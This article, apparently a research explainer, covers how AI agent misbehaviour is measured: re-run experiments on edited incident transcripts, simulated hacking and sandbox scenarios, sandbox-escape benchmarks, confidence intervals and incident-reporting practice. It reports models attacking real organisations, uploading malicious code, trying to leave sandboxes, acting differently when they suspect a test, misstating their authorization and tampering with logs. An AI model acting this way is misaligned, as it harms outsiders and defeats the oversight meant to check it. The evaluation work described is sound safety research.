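The opposite objection is that the newest models score well because they recognize the trap. Anthropic seems to take this seriously. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's post on Siren has a section on evaluation awareness, and claudenews reports the company's caution that newer models may be behaving more carefully because they suspect a test. This seems slightly inconsistent with what O'Rahilly told WIRED, unless the effect varies by model or situation.

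Suspicion may not explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored almost the same for evaluation awareness in Anthropic's audits (36% and 35%), yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside material in 12.7% of Siren's scenarios and Opus 5.5 in at most 1.6%. If awareness were the main cause, we would expect a larger difference between their audit scores.

This comparison isn't conclusive, because the audits used different scenarios, and a model may find Siren easier or harder to recognize as a test. Two models that suspect a test equally often may also react differently to the suspicion, as Fable 5.1 and 5.2 did in peralice's experiment. The case is weakest for Mythos 5.2, which had the highest awareness score of the four models and is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2.

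Siren's findings about wording are probably more reliable than its absolute rates. Siren compares each model with itself in similar scenarios, so a constant level of suspicion would affect both sides of the comparison. However, a list of rules about the sandbox could make a model more suspicious, which might explain some of the 68% to 96% reduction.

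## How can a real incident be turned into an experiment?

Siren's scenarios are invented, so they may leave out whatever made a model misbehave in a real case. A recorded incident includes those circumstances, but it happened only once. Researchers can resample the transcript by re-running the model many times from a chosen point, sometimes with the evidence edited. They can also rebuild the situation in a simulation and run models through it from the start. Anthropic did both in its September 2026 assessment of the incidents in its partner's test environment. UK AISI has since done both for the case in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

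### Editing the evidence

A language model chooses each action based on the text in front of it, with some randomness. Researchers can therefore cut off a transcript just before a harmful action and have the model write the next step dozens of times. If they change one detail and the model behaves differently, that detail probably caused the change. When a re-run lasts several steps, another Claude model simulates the result of each command, so the agent never touches a real system.

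In the clearest example, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company even after recognizing that the company was real. It may have thought it had permission, or it may not have cared. Anthropic reran the model with the original transcript and with three edited versions.

| Version of the transcript | Re-runs in which the model acted against the company | Re-runs in which it did more than read pages or data |
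|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 69% | 21% |
| With a registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| With a notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| With a message to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are all consistent with 48 re-runs per version. If there were 48, then 69% and 67% differ by a single re-run, so the registration record had no visible effect. The notice cut the rate by two-thirds, and almost all the remaining cases were reading.

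Opus 4.7's behaviour therefore depended much more on whether it saw a notice to keep out than on more proof that the company was real. The original transcript couldn't have shown this, because that run contained neither the record nor the notice. Asking the model wouldn't have settled it either. When researchers interrupted the run to question it, it said the company was real in 89% of its answers and that it had authorization in 75%. But when they asked who had granted the authorization, it admitted every time that it had none.

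Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real, so it learned little from the registration record. The experiment doesn't show what the model would have done if it had thought the company was fake. In July, Anthropic suggested that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The re-runs make this more plausible for Opus 4.7, although they tested a prohibition added mid-run, after the model had found the company.

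### Why Mythos 5 kept going

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry while writing that its internet access was simulated. If it continued only because it believed this, evidence that the access was real should have changed its behaviour.

Anthropic's researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to the plan and added evidence that the system was real, such as genuine security certificates. The share of re-runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of re-runs, a similar rate to that without the added evidence.

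A blunt statement worked better. When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a copy made for the exercise, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of re-runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. Anthropic considers it a good sign that the model avoided real targets, but is worried that weaker evidence didn't have the same effect.

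The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read before acting, it stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work came after the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. These figures are all multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 replays each. That is enough to show a fall from 90% to 40%, but not exactly how the rate changes with each turn. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a plan mainly because it has already started, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

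That is consistent with Siren's finding that rules in the system prompt work well. Siren's agents read the rules before they had done anything wrong, whereas Mythos 5 was already in the middle of an attack.

#### UK AISI's version of the experiment

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI edited a summary instead of a full transcript. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent periodically replaces its record with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 corrections indicating in various ways that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

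After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet when the researchers let it continue its task with 16 corrections, it went on with the attack in all 25 runs. (They counted preparing an attack as continuing.) When the agent's own notes included an extra section prohibiting the attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Those notes also still listed the attack among its next steps, so the result isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.7's 0% after an explicit message.

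Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked when they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed the gap. The results for both questions are a reason not to judge an agent by interviewing it, since a model can answer a direct question correctly and then fail to act on that answer during a long task.

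### A model that stopped, and why

The internal research model stopped its attack in the real incident after recognizing a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs. Each re-run lasted at most ten actions, so the model might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If it instead tends to stick with its earlier decisions, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

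In another edit, the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and the model never backed off. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it. The model backed off every time when the opening stated that the situation was real, never when it stated that the internet was simulated, and 14% of the time when it was neutral. The research model therefore did act on the conclusion that its target was real, but it seldom reached that conclusion by itself.

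The model's original target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, which made the task impossible. When the researchers changed the instructions to say that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every re-run, within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task in only 40% of re-runs, even with ten turns to do so. This is probably the most practical finding in the assessment, because evaluators can easily give a model a way to end a broken task.

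### Would other models have done the same?

Anthropic also gave the three transcripts to nine models, including the three that had produced them. Each model took over just before a harmful step and wrote one turn. The table shows roughly how often the original model and two newer ones did not take that step.

| Transcript | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
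| The research model attacks its target's neighbours | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 attacks the real company | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did well on all three. The other results don't show steady progress from older models to newer ones. On the research model's transcript, Opus 5 did worse than the much older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which held back about 85% of the time.

A model in this experiment continues work it didn't do. One turn shows little about whether the model would have reached that point itself or what it would do next. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the original models. Each starting point comes from a run that went wrong, so we should expect the model that produced it to go wrong there more often than the others.

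Small differences in method also affect the measured rate. Opus 4.7 went ahead in about 83% of these single-turn tests but acted against the company in 69% of the unedited re-runs described earlier. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between versions of a transcript than in any single rate, partly because an AI grader does the counting. A grader that is too strict or too lenient should skew the results for every version in much the same way.

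### Rebuilding the situation in simulation

To find out whether a model would get into trouble by itself, researchers have to run it from the start. Anthropic built three simulated scenarios with the help of an auditor, an AI model that makes up the results of the agent's commands and the messages the agent receives.

One scenario was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, onto a simulated internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another used tasks from software engineering, data work and IT operations that an agent couldn't complete without probing or breaking its sandbox. The last was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

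| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave in the sandbox task | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
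| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 clearly stood out in the hacking exercise, which had 150 runs. Anthropic also calls it the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's chart shows Sonnet 4.6 at 70%, Mythos 5 at 59% and Opus 4.6 at 56%.

Anthropic presents Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as an improvement, and they do improve on Mythos 5. But in the hacking exercise, both scored somewhat worse than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the sandbox task, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs, so a model that shows restraint in ordinary work may not show it when told to attack something.

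A row of zeros like the one for Hugging Face is hard to interpret, because perhaps no model would attack in that scenario. But Anthropic also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit loopholes in its rewards. That variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, so the scenario can lead a model to attack. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the zeros either, because Anthropic deliberately kept the required attacks simple.

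The result suggests that this kind of training can make such an attack more likely. It doesn't show that the training caused the real attack, which involved OpenAI's models and hundreds of agents working together.

Simulations can also test changes in training. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it further with more exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. It then scored the new version for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the midway version. Because the new and released versions came from the same starting point, comparing them gives better evidence about training than comparing two different models.

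#### UK AISI's much lower rates

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% (one run in 300). Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Both teams found Mythos 5 the worst by a wide margin, so that finding is fairly secure. But Anthropic's rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%, while UK AISI's rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3%. Much of this difference may come from what the teams counted, since faking an identity was enough in Anthropic's exercise and UK AISI required an attempted delivery. The scenarios and auditors also differed. Neither figure for Mythos 5.1 says much about how dangerous it is in a hacking exercise unless the definition is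 given too.

Two models can also get the same score for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 didn't attack, its reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly described practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5's in the runs where it didn't attack. GPT-5.5's 0% may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill or opportunity.

### Auditors that push, and models that guess right

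Anthropic warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor actively tries to draw out bad behaviour. Unlike Siren's fixed scenarios, an auditor can adjust the situation in response to what a model does. This makes it better at finding failures than at measuring how common they are. It also makes comparisons between models less certain, and Anthropic has reservations about the exact ranking of its models in these tests.

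The other main difficulty is that the agents often worked out that they were in a simulation. In every run of the hacking exercise that included a severely harmful action, the model had expressed the view that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. An AI model had in fact written the people's messages.

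Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model correctly identifies the situation as simulated. Such a model has made no factual mistake, so the rates measured in simulation could be weak evidence of how it would treat real people. Their reason for still counting the behaviour is that models also describe real situations as simulated, as Claude did in the July incidents. They cite OpenAI's finding that one of its models showed signs of believing this in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

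Järviniemi and colleagues have the better argument for Mythos 5, because the edited transcripts show that it often continued even after writing that its target might be real. Their case is weaker for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do severe harm even when they reached that conclusion. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hardest to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model wrote that the results of its commands were made up.

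A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its score too low. In UK AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 60% to 0.3% is due to better conduct rather than evaluation awareness.

### How can 82% and 6 in 141,006 both be true?

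In its July search, Anthropic found that Claude had broken into a real organization's systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. Mythos 5's rate in the simulated hacking exercise was 82%, about 19,000 times higher. The rates in UK AISI's real tests fall between these two.

| Runs | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 only | At least one severely harmful action | 82% of 150 |
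| UK AISI's tests on the live internet, Mythos 5 only | An unsanctioned action against outsiders | 21% (9 of 43) |
| UK AISI's tests on the live internet, all models | An unsanctioned action against outsiders | 8% (10 of 122) |
| Anthropic's July search, all Claude models | A break-in at a real organization | 0.004% (6 of 141,006) |

The main difference is how often the agent had both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic designed the simulated exercise so that every run had an impossible task and a way out of the sandbox. Anthropic's July search also included runs where the agent had no way out or could solve its task as intended.

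Suppose, for illustration, that every model misbehaved in 82% of runs where both conditions were present. Six bad runs would then require only about seven such runs among the 141,006. At UK AISI's rate of 21%, they would require about 29. The July count is consistent with either rate, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how often a model misbehaves under those conditions.

The two figures also count different things. A simulated run counted if the model faked an identity, while the July search counted only successful break-ins at real organizations. Only one of the six runs involved Mythos 5, and four involved Opus 4.7, which did something severely harmful in just 22% of its simulated runs.

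Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that UK AISI's rates come from a single challenge with a deliberately open internet connection. The agents therefore had an opportunity to reach outsiders in every run, as in the simulation, but no auditor was trying to provoke them. Of these figures, 21% is probably the best predictor of what Mythos 5 would do in a similar test with a live connection, though 43 runs leave a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%.

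## How should containment results be reported?

Readers can interpret a misbehavior rate only if they know which runs it covers, since Claude can misbehave in 82% of one set of runs and 0.004% of another. Skill scores need the same context. For example, "Claude Mythos Preview escapes 84% of the time" is a poor summary of the model's SandboxEscapeBench result, because a reader could take it to apply to any sandbox.

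A fair summary is that Marchand and colleagues told Mythos Preview to escape from 18 unmonitored containers with known weaknesses, and gave it five runs at each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. It got the flag in 76 of 90 runs, or 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 91%. In the other 14 runs, it crashed the sandbox.

### What to publish with a score

The table lists details that can change what a containment score means, and what the SandboxEscapeBench paper gives for each.

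| Detail | What Marchand and colleagues published |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The agent has a command line in a Linux container, knows it must escape, and succeeds by reading a file on the host |
| Sandbox version and settings | The weakness in each task, and the code that builds the sandboxes |
| Model version | The models' names and, for Mythos Preview, a note that UK AISI used the same version in another published test |
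| Safeguards | The full prompt and how often models refused, but apparently not which of the developers' filters were active |
| Budget | 2.5 million tokens per run for the first nine models, 100 million for the newer ones |
| Attempts | Five runs per task, with up to a million submitted answers in each run |
| Number of runs | 803 of 810 planned runs in the first round, and all 450 in the second |
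| Scoring rule | The answer must match the flag exactly, and a crash counts as a failure |
| Missing or interrupted runs | 7 missing runs, plus errors in 13 runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and 11 by GPT-5.4 Pro |

This account is thorough but has some gaps. The paper gives the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, only as the provider's default, and providers can change their defaults. It names Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in different places as the model that reviewed the transcripts. It also doesn't make clear how interrupted runs affect the scores.

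Reports should list safeguards separately because they can change the result completely. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A score from a model without filters helps judge the model itself, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

Official guidance supports this kind of detail. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government body that houses CAISI, released a draft guide called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, and it describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the draft asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and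 avoid overgeneralizing.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (The Box Commons, 2026) notes that one of the draft's nine practices is titled "Report Qualified Claims". It also points out that evaluation results increasingly influence certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and that many of the people who use them aren't technical. Those readers may never open an appendix, so the main conditions should appear next to the score.

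NIST's draft is also the basis for *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test in their report and to record any changes they make during testing, with the reason for each change and its effect on the results. If a model does the scoring, they should compare its judgements with people's on a representative sample.

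The network's guide doesn't cover tests of agents or of propensity, though it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. For the additional problems agents raise, including how to configure the sandbox, it refers readers to sources including NIST's draft and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. NIST has since asked for comments on another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but that draft is about a different kind of test, which measures how much an AI system improves what people can do.

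### The interval around a success rate

If Marchand and colleagues ran Mythos Preview another 90 times, they would probably get a slightly different number of successes. Their paper expresses this uncertainty with the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *p* is the share that succeeded, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Mythos Preview, *n* is 90 and *p* is 76/90, or 0.844. The formula becomes:

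(0.844 + 0.021 ± 0.078) ÷ 1.043

The Wilson method gives an interval from 75.6% to 90.5%. A simpler and more familiar method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it is unreliable when that rate is near 0% or 100%. After five successes in five runs, it would give an interval of 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies no uncertainty. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 57% to 100%.

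The choice of what to count can matter more than the interval. The same 90 runs produce these results:

| What the evaluator counts | Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that got the flag | 76 of 90 (84%) | 76–91% |
| Runs that got the flag, leaving out those that crashed | 76 of 76 (100%) | 95–100% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 18 of 18 (100%) | 82–100% |

The last row depends heavily on the number of tries, so "solved at least once" means little without that number. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of success in each run, it has about a 23% chance of solving the task at least once in five runs, and over a 99% chance in a hundred.

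Some readers will want to know how consistently an agent succeeds. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on 500 benchmark runs to argue that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. On SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5 solved nine tasks at least once and eight of them every time, so measuring reliability adds little for that model. It adds more for Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once but solved one of them in only one of five runs.

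### When an agent never succeeds

A score of zero is easy to misread as proof that an agent can't do something. Suppose an agent fails all five runs of a task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of five failures is (1 − *p*)⁵. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we can set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

An agent that escapes 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row in one set of five runs out of 20. More runs lower the limit:

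| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger numbers, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and conditions stay the same. It doesn't predict how the agent would do with a larger budget or a better prompt.

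SandboxEscapeBench shows how little can be learned from five runs. Mythos Preview solved one task once in five runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 never solved it. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate of about 4% to 62%, and zero in five is compatible with a rate of up to 45%. These ranges overlap, so that task alone doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better than the others. The evidence for that is its higher score across all 18 tasks.

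The same arithmetic applies to propensity, where evaluators hope to see no misbehaviour. A hundred clean runs can't rule out a 3% misbehaviour rate, which would be very high for a product that people use millions of times a day. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one run in a million, evaluators would need about three million clean runs in suitable conditions. Few teams could do that many, so a report of zero incidents should always include the number of runs.

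### Five runs of one task are not five tasks

The Wilson interval assumes that the 90 runs are independent, but they consist of five runs at each of 18 tasks, and runs at the same task tend to end the same way. With GPT-5, the result of one run at each task would be enough to predict nearly all the others.

Statisticians handle this by estimating how many independent runs the data are worth:

effective number of runs = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

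Here *m* is the number of runs per task. The correlation *r* measures how similar runs of the same task are, from 0 (no more similar than runs of different tasks) to 1 (always the same result). For GPT-5, *r* is about 0.96, so its 90 planned runs give about as much information as 19 independent runs. With 9 successes in 18 runs, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 29% to 71%, about twice as wide as the published 40% to 60%.

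Running each task more times would barely narrow GPT-5's interval. With 50 runs per task instead of five, and the same correlation, its 900 runs would still be equivalent to only about 19 independent runs. Adding tasks would narrow it, because each would test a different weakness. Mythos Preview's results were less all-or-nothing on each task, so the same correction would widen its interval by less.

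The wider interval isn't always the right one. NIST's AI 800-3, a guide published in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set of questions they represent. If GPT-5 were run on the same 18 tasks again, its score would probably change by only a few points. The published interval of 40% to 60% is therefore wider than necessary for predicting a repeat of the benchmark, but it is too narrow for predicting performance on new tasks of the same kind.

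According to Future Ethics, one problem AI 800-3 identifies is that evaluators often calculate intervals with methods that don't fit the quantity they want to estimate. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) was an early call for reporting uncertainty with model scores. AI 800-3 goes further by using generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how much results vary between questions and between a model's repeated attempts at the same question. NIST tried this method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and also used it to estimate how difficult each question was.

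Those benchmarks consist of questions and answers, and 18 containers give such a method much less data. Marchand and colleagues also chose their tasks to cover different kinds of weakness rather than drawing them at random from all faulty containers, so even the interval of 29% to 71% can't show how often GPT-5 would escape from the containers that companies use. Evaluators can at least publish the result of every run at every task, so that readers can calculate the interval that suits their question.

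### What an incident report should contain

An incident report can include enough detail for outsiders to judge what the incident is evidence of, even though it can't provide a controlled comparison. The 2026 disclosures vary a lot in how well they do this.

| What to include | How the 2026 disclosures compare |
|---|---|
| How many runs people searched, and how many gave the agent an opportunity | UK AISI gave both, but Anthropic gave only the number it searched |
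| The state of the boundary and the agent's instructions | Readers can find both for all the main cases, though for OpenAI partly through METR |
| Which models took part, and which safeguards were off | OpenAI and Anthropic described the conditions, but each had an incident involving an unreleased model that outsiders can't test |
| When things happened, and when people noticed and acted | OpenAI's August chronology is the most detailed |
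| The harm to outsiders | Later accounts from both OpenAI and Anthropic were worse than the first ones |
| The transcripts, or the reason for withholding them | Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and withheld others to protect the organizations affected |
| Who was able to change the text | METR states this at the top of its reports |

The number of runs matters even when nothing went wrong. In August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a more detailed update. The statement didn't give the number of runs scanned, so readers can't work out how high the rate of such hacking could still be. By contrast, Anthropic gave both the number of bad runs (nine) and the total (43) when it described Mythos 5's conduct in UK AISI's tests.

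Publishing quickly can also introduce errors. Anthropic published its first account a week after it began searching, before it had studied the transcripts closely, and later withdrew what it had written about Claude's beliefs. Waiting until September would have avoided the mistake but delayed the warning to other companies to check their own test environments. It is better to publish the facts quickly and leave the model's motives for a later report. Updates should also be easy to spot. When Anthropic corrected a small error in its July post, the name of an evaluation, it added a dated note.

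The records themselves may also be unreliable. In a summary of METR's findings, the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An incident report should therefore state whether investigators could compare the transcripts with records that the agents could not alter.

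Readers also need to know why a company chose to report one incident and not another. If one company publishes every minor breach and another publishes only the attacks that reach the news, the first will look more dangerous. Anthropic said in September that it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, to find out what drove the behaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced it.

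### Who investigates, and on what terms

A company that investigates its own model knows it best but also has the most to lose from what it finds. METR would prefer independent researchers to carry out such investigations, or at least to review them in depth. The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers are allowed to see and who controls the published text.

OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings on the Hugging Face attack on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This let readers see at once where the accounts differed, including on why the agents had attacked. But the outside investigation had a narrow scope. Its dates were 26 June to 13 July according to the published report, and OpenAI defined 7 to 13 July as part of the incident, according to the investigators' summary.

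A LessWrong commenter on METR's report complained that OpenAI had restricted the investigators to seven questions, which didn't include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The complaint about scope is reasonable, because OpenAI's own report traces the trouble back to early May and agents escaped from a container on 19 July, so important events fall outside both periods.

Control over the text can matter as much as access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, discloses that it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and that the company could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows, and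 they can't tell whether it has blocked any others.

METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents has a broader scope than its work at OpenAI. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. In July, Anthropic had also discussed letting METR run the models involved. Without that access, METR couldn't repeat Anthropic's experiments re-running its models from edited transcripts, because one of those models is unreleased.

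As of early December 2026, METR appears to have published no findings on these incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. The public explanation of why Claude attacked those organizations still comes mainly from Anthropic, which built Claude.

Later work may be easier to interpret because Anthropic has since given METR researchers employee-level access to its systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). According to Anthropic's announcement, the company can't veto the resulting reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

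### Private test sets

The case for publishing the full test is weaker than the case for publishing the full results. Models can learn the solutions to public tasks during training, which evaluators call contamination. People could also misuse detailed descriptions of attacks.

UK AISI published the 18 tasks of SandboxEscapeBench and kept a separate set private. Misuse is a weaker reason for the private set than contamination, because the public tasks rely on weaknesses that are already documented. Contamination is harder to avoid. Marchand and colleagues' paper includes excerpts from successful runs and explains the shortcuts that models found, so even a model that has never seen the code could learn from the paper.

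Other evaluators have taken a similar approach. The international network's guide recommends keeping a benchmark's questions, answers or both private to reduce contamination. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that grades models on data they haven't seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will start with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*), so it won't yet produce results on containment.

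Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes. Public documentation made it possible to notice that two of SandboxBench's challenges were impossible in the published run. The same fault in a private set would lower every model's score, and only the evaluator could discover it. A private set may also become less private with use, since testing a model through its developer's own service sends the tasks to the developer.

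An evaluator can keep the tasks secret and still publish most of what readers need, including the threat model, the number of tasks and their difficulty, the scoring rule, the budget, and the number of runs. It can also let another organization inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing scores on the public and private tasks side by side would help too. A model that did much better on the public tasks might have learned their solutions, though the private ones might also be harder.

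Withholding a test's answers protects the measurement, but withholding the method is much harder to justify, because nobody outside can then tell what a pass means. In August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it didn't release the document or the measures that testers would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).
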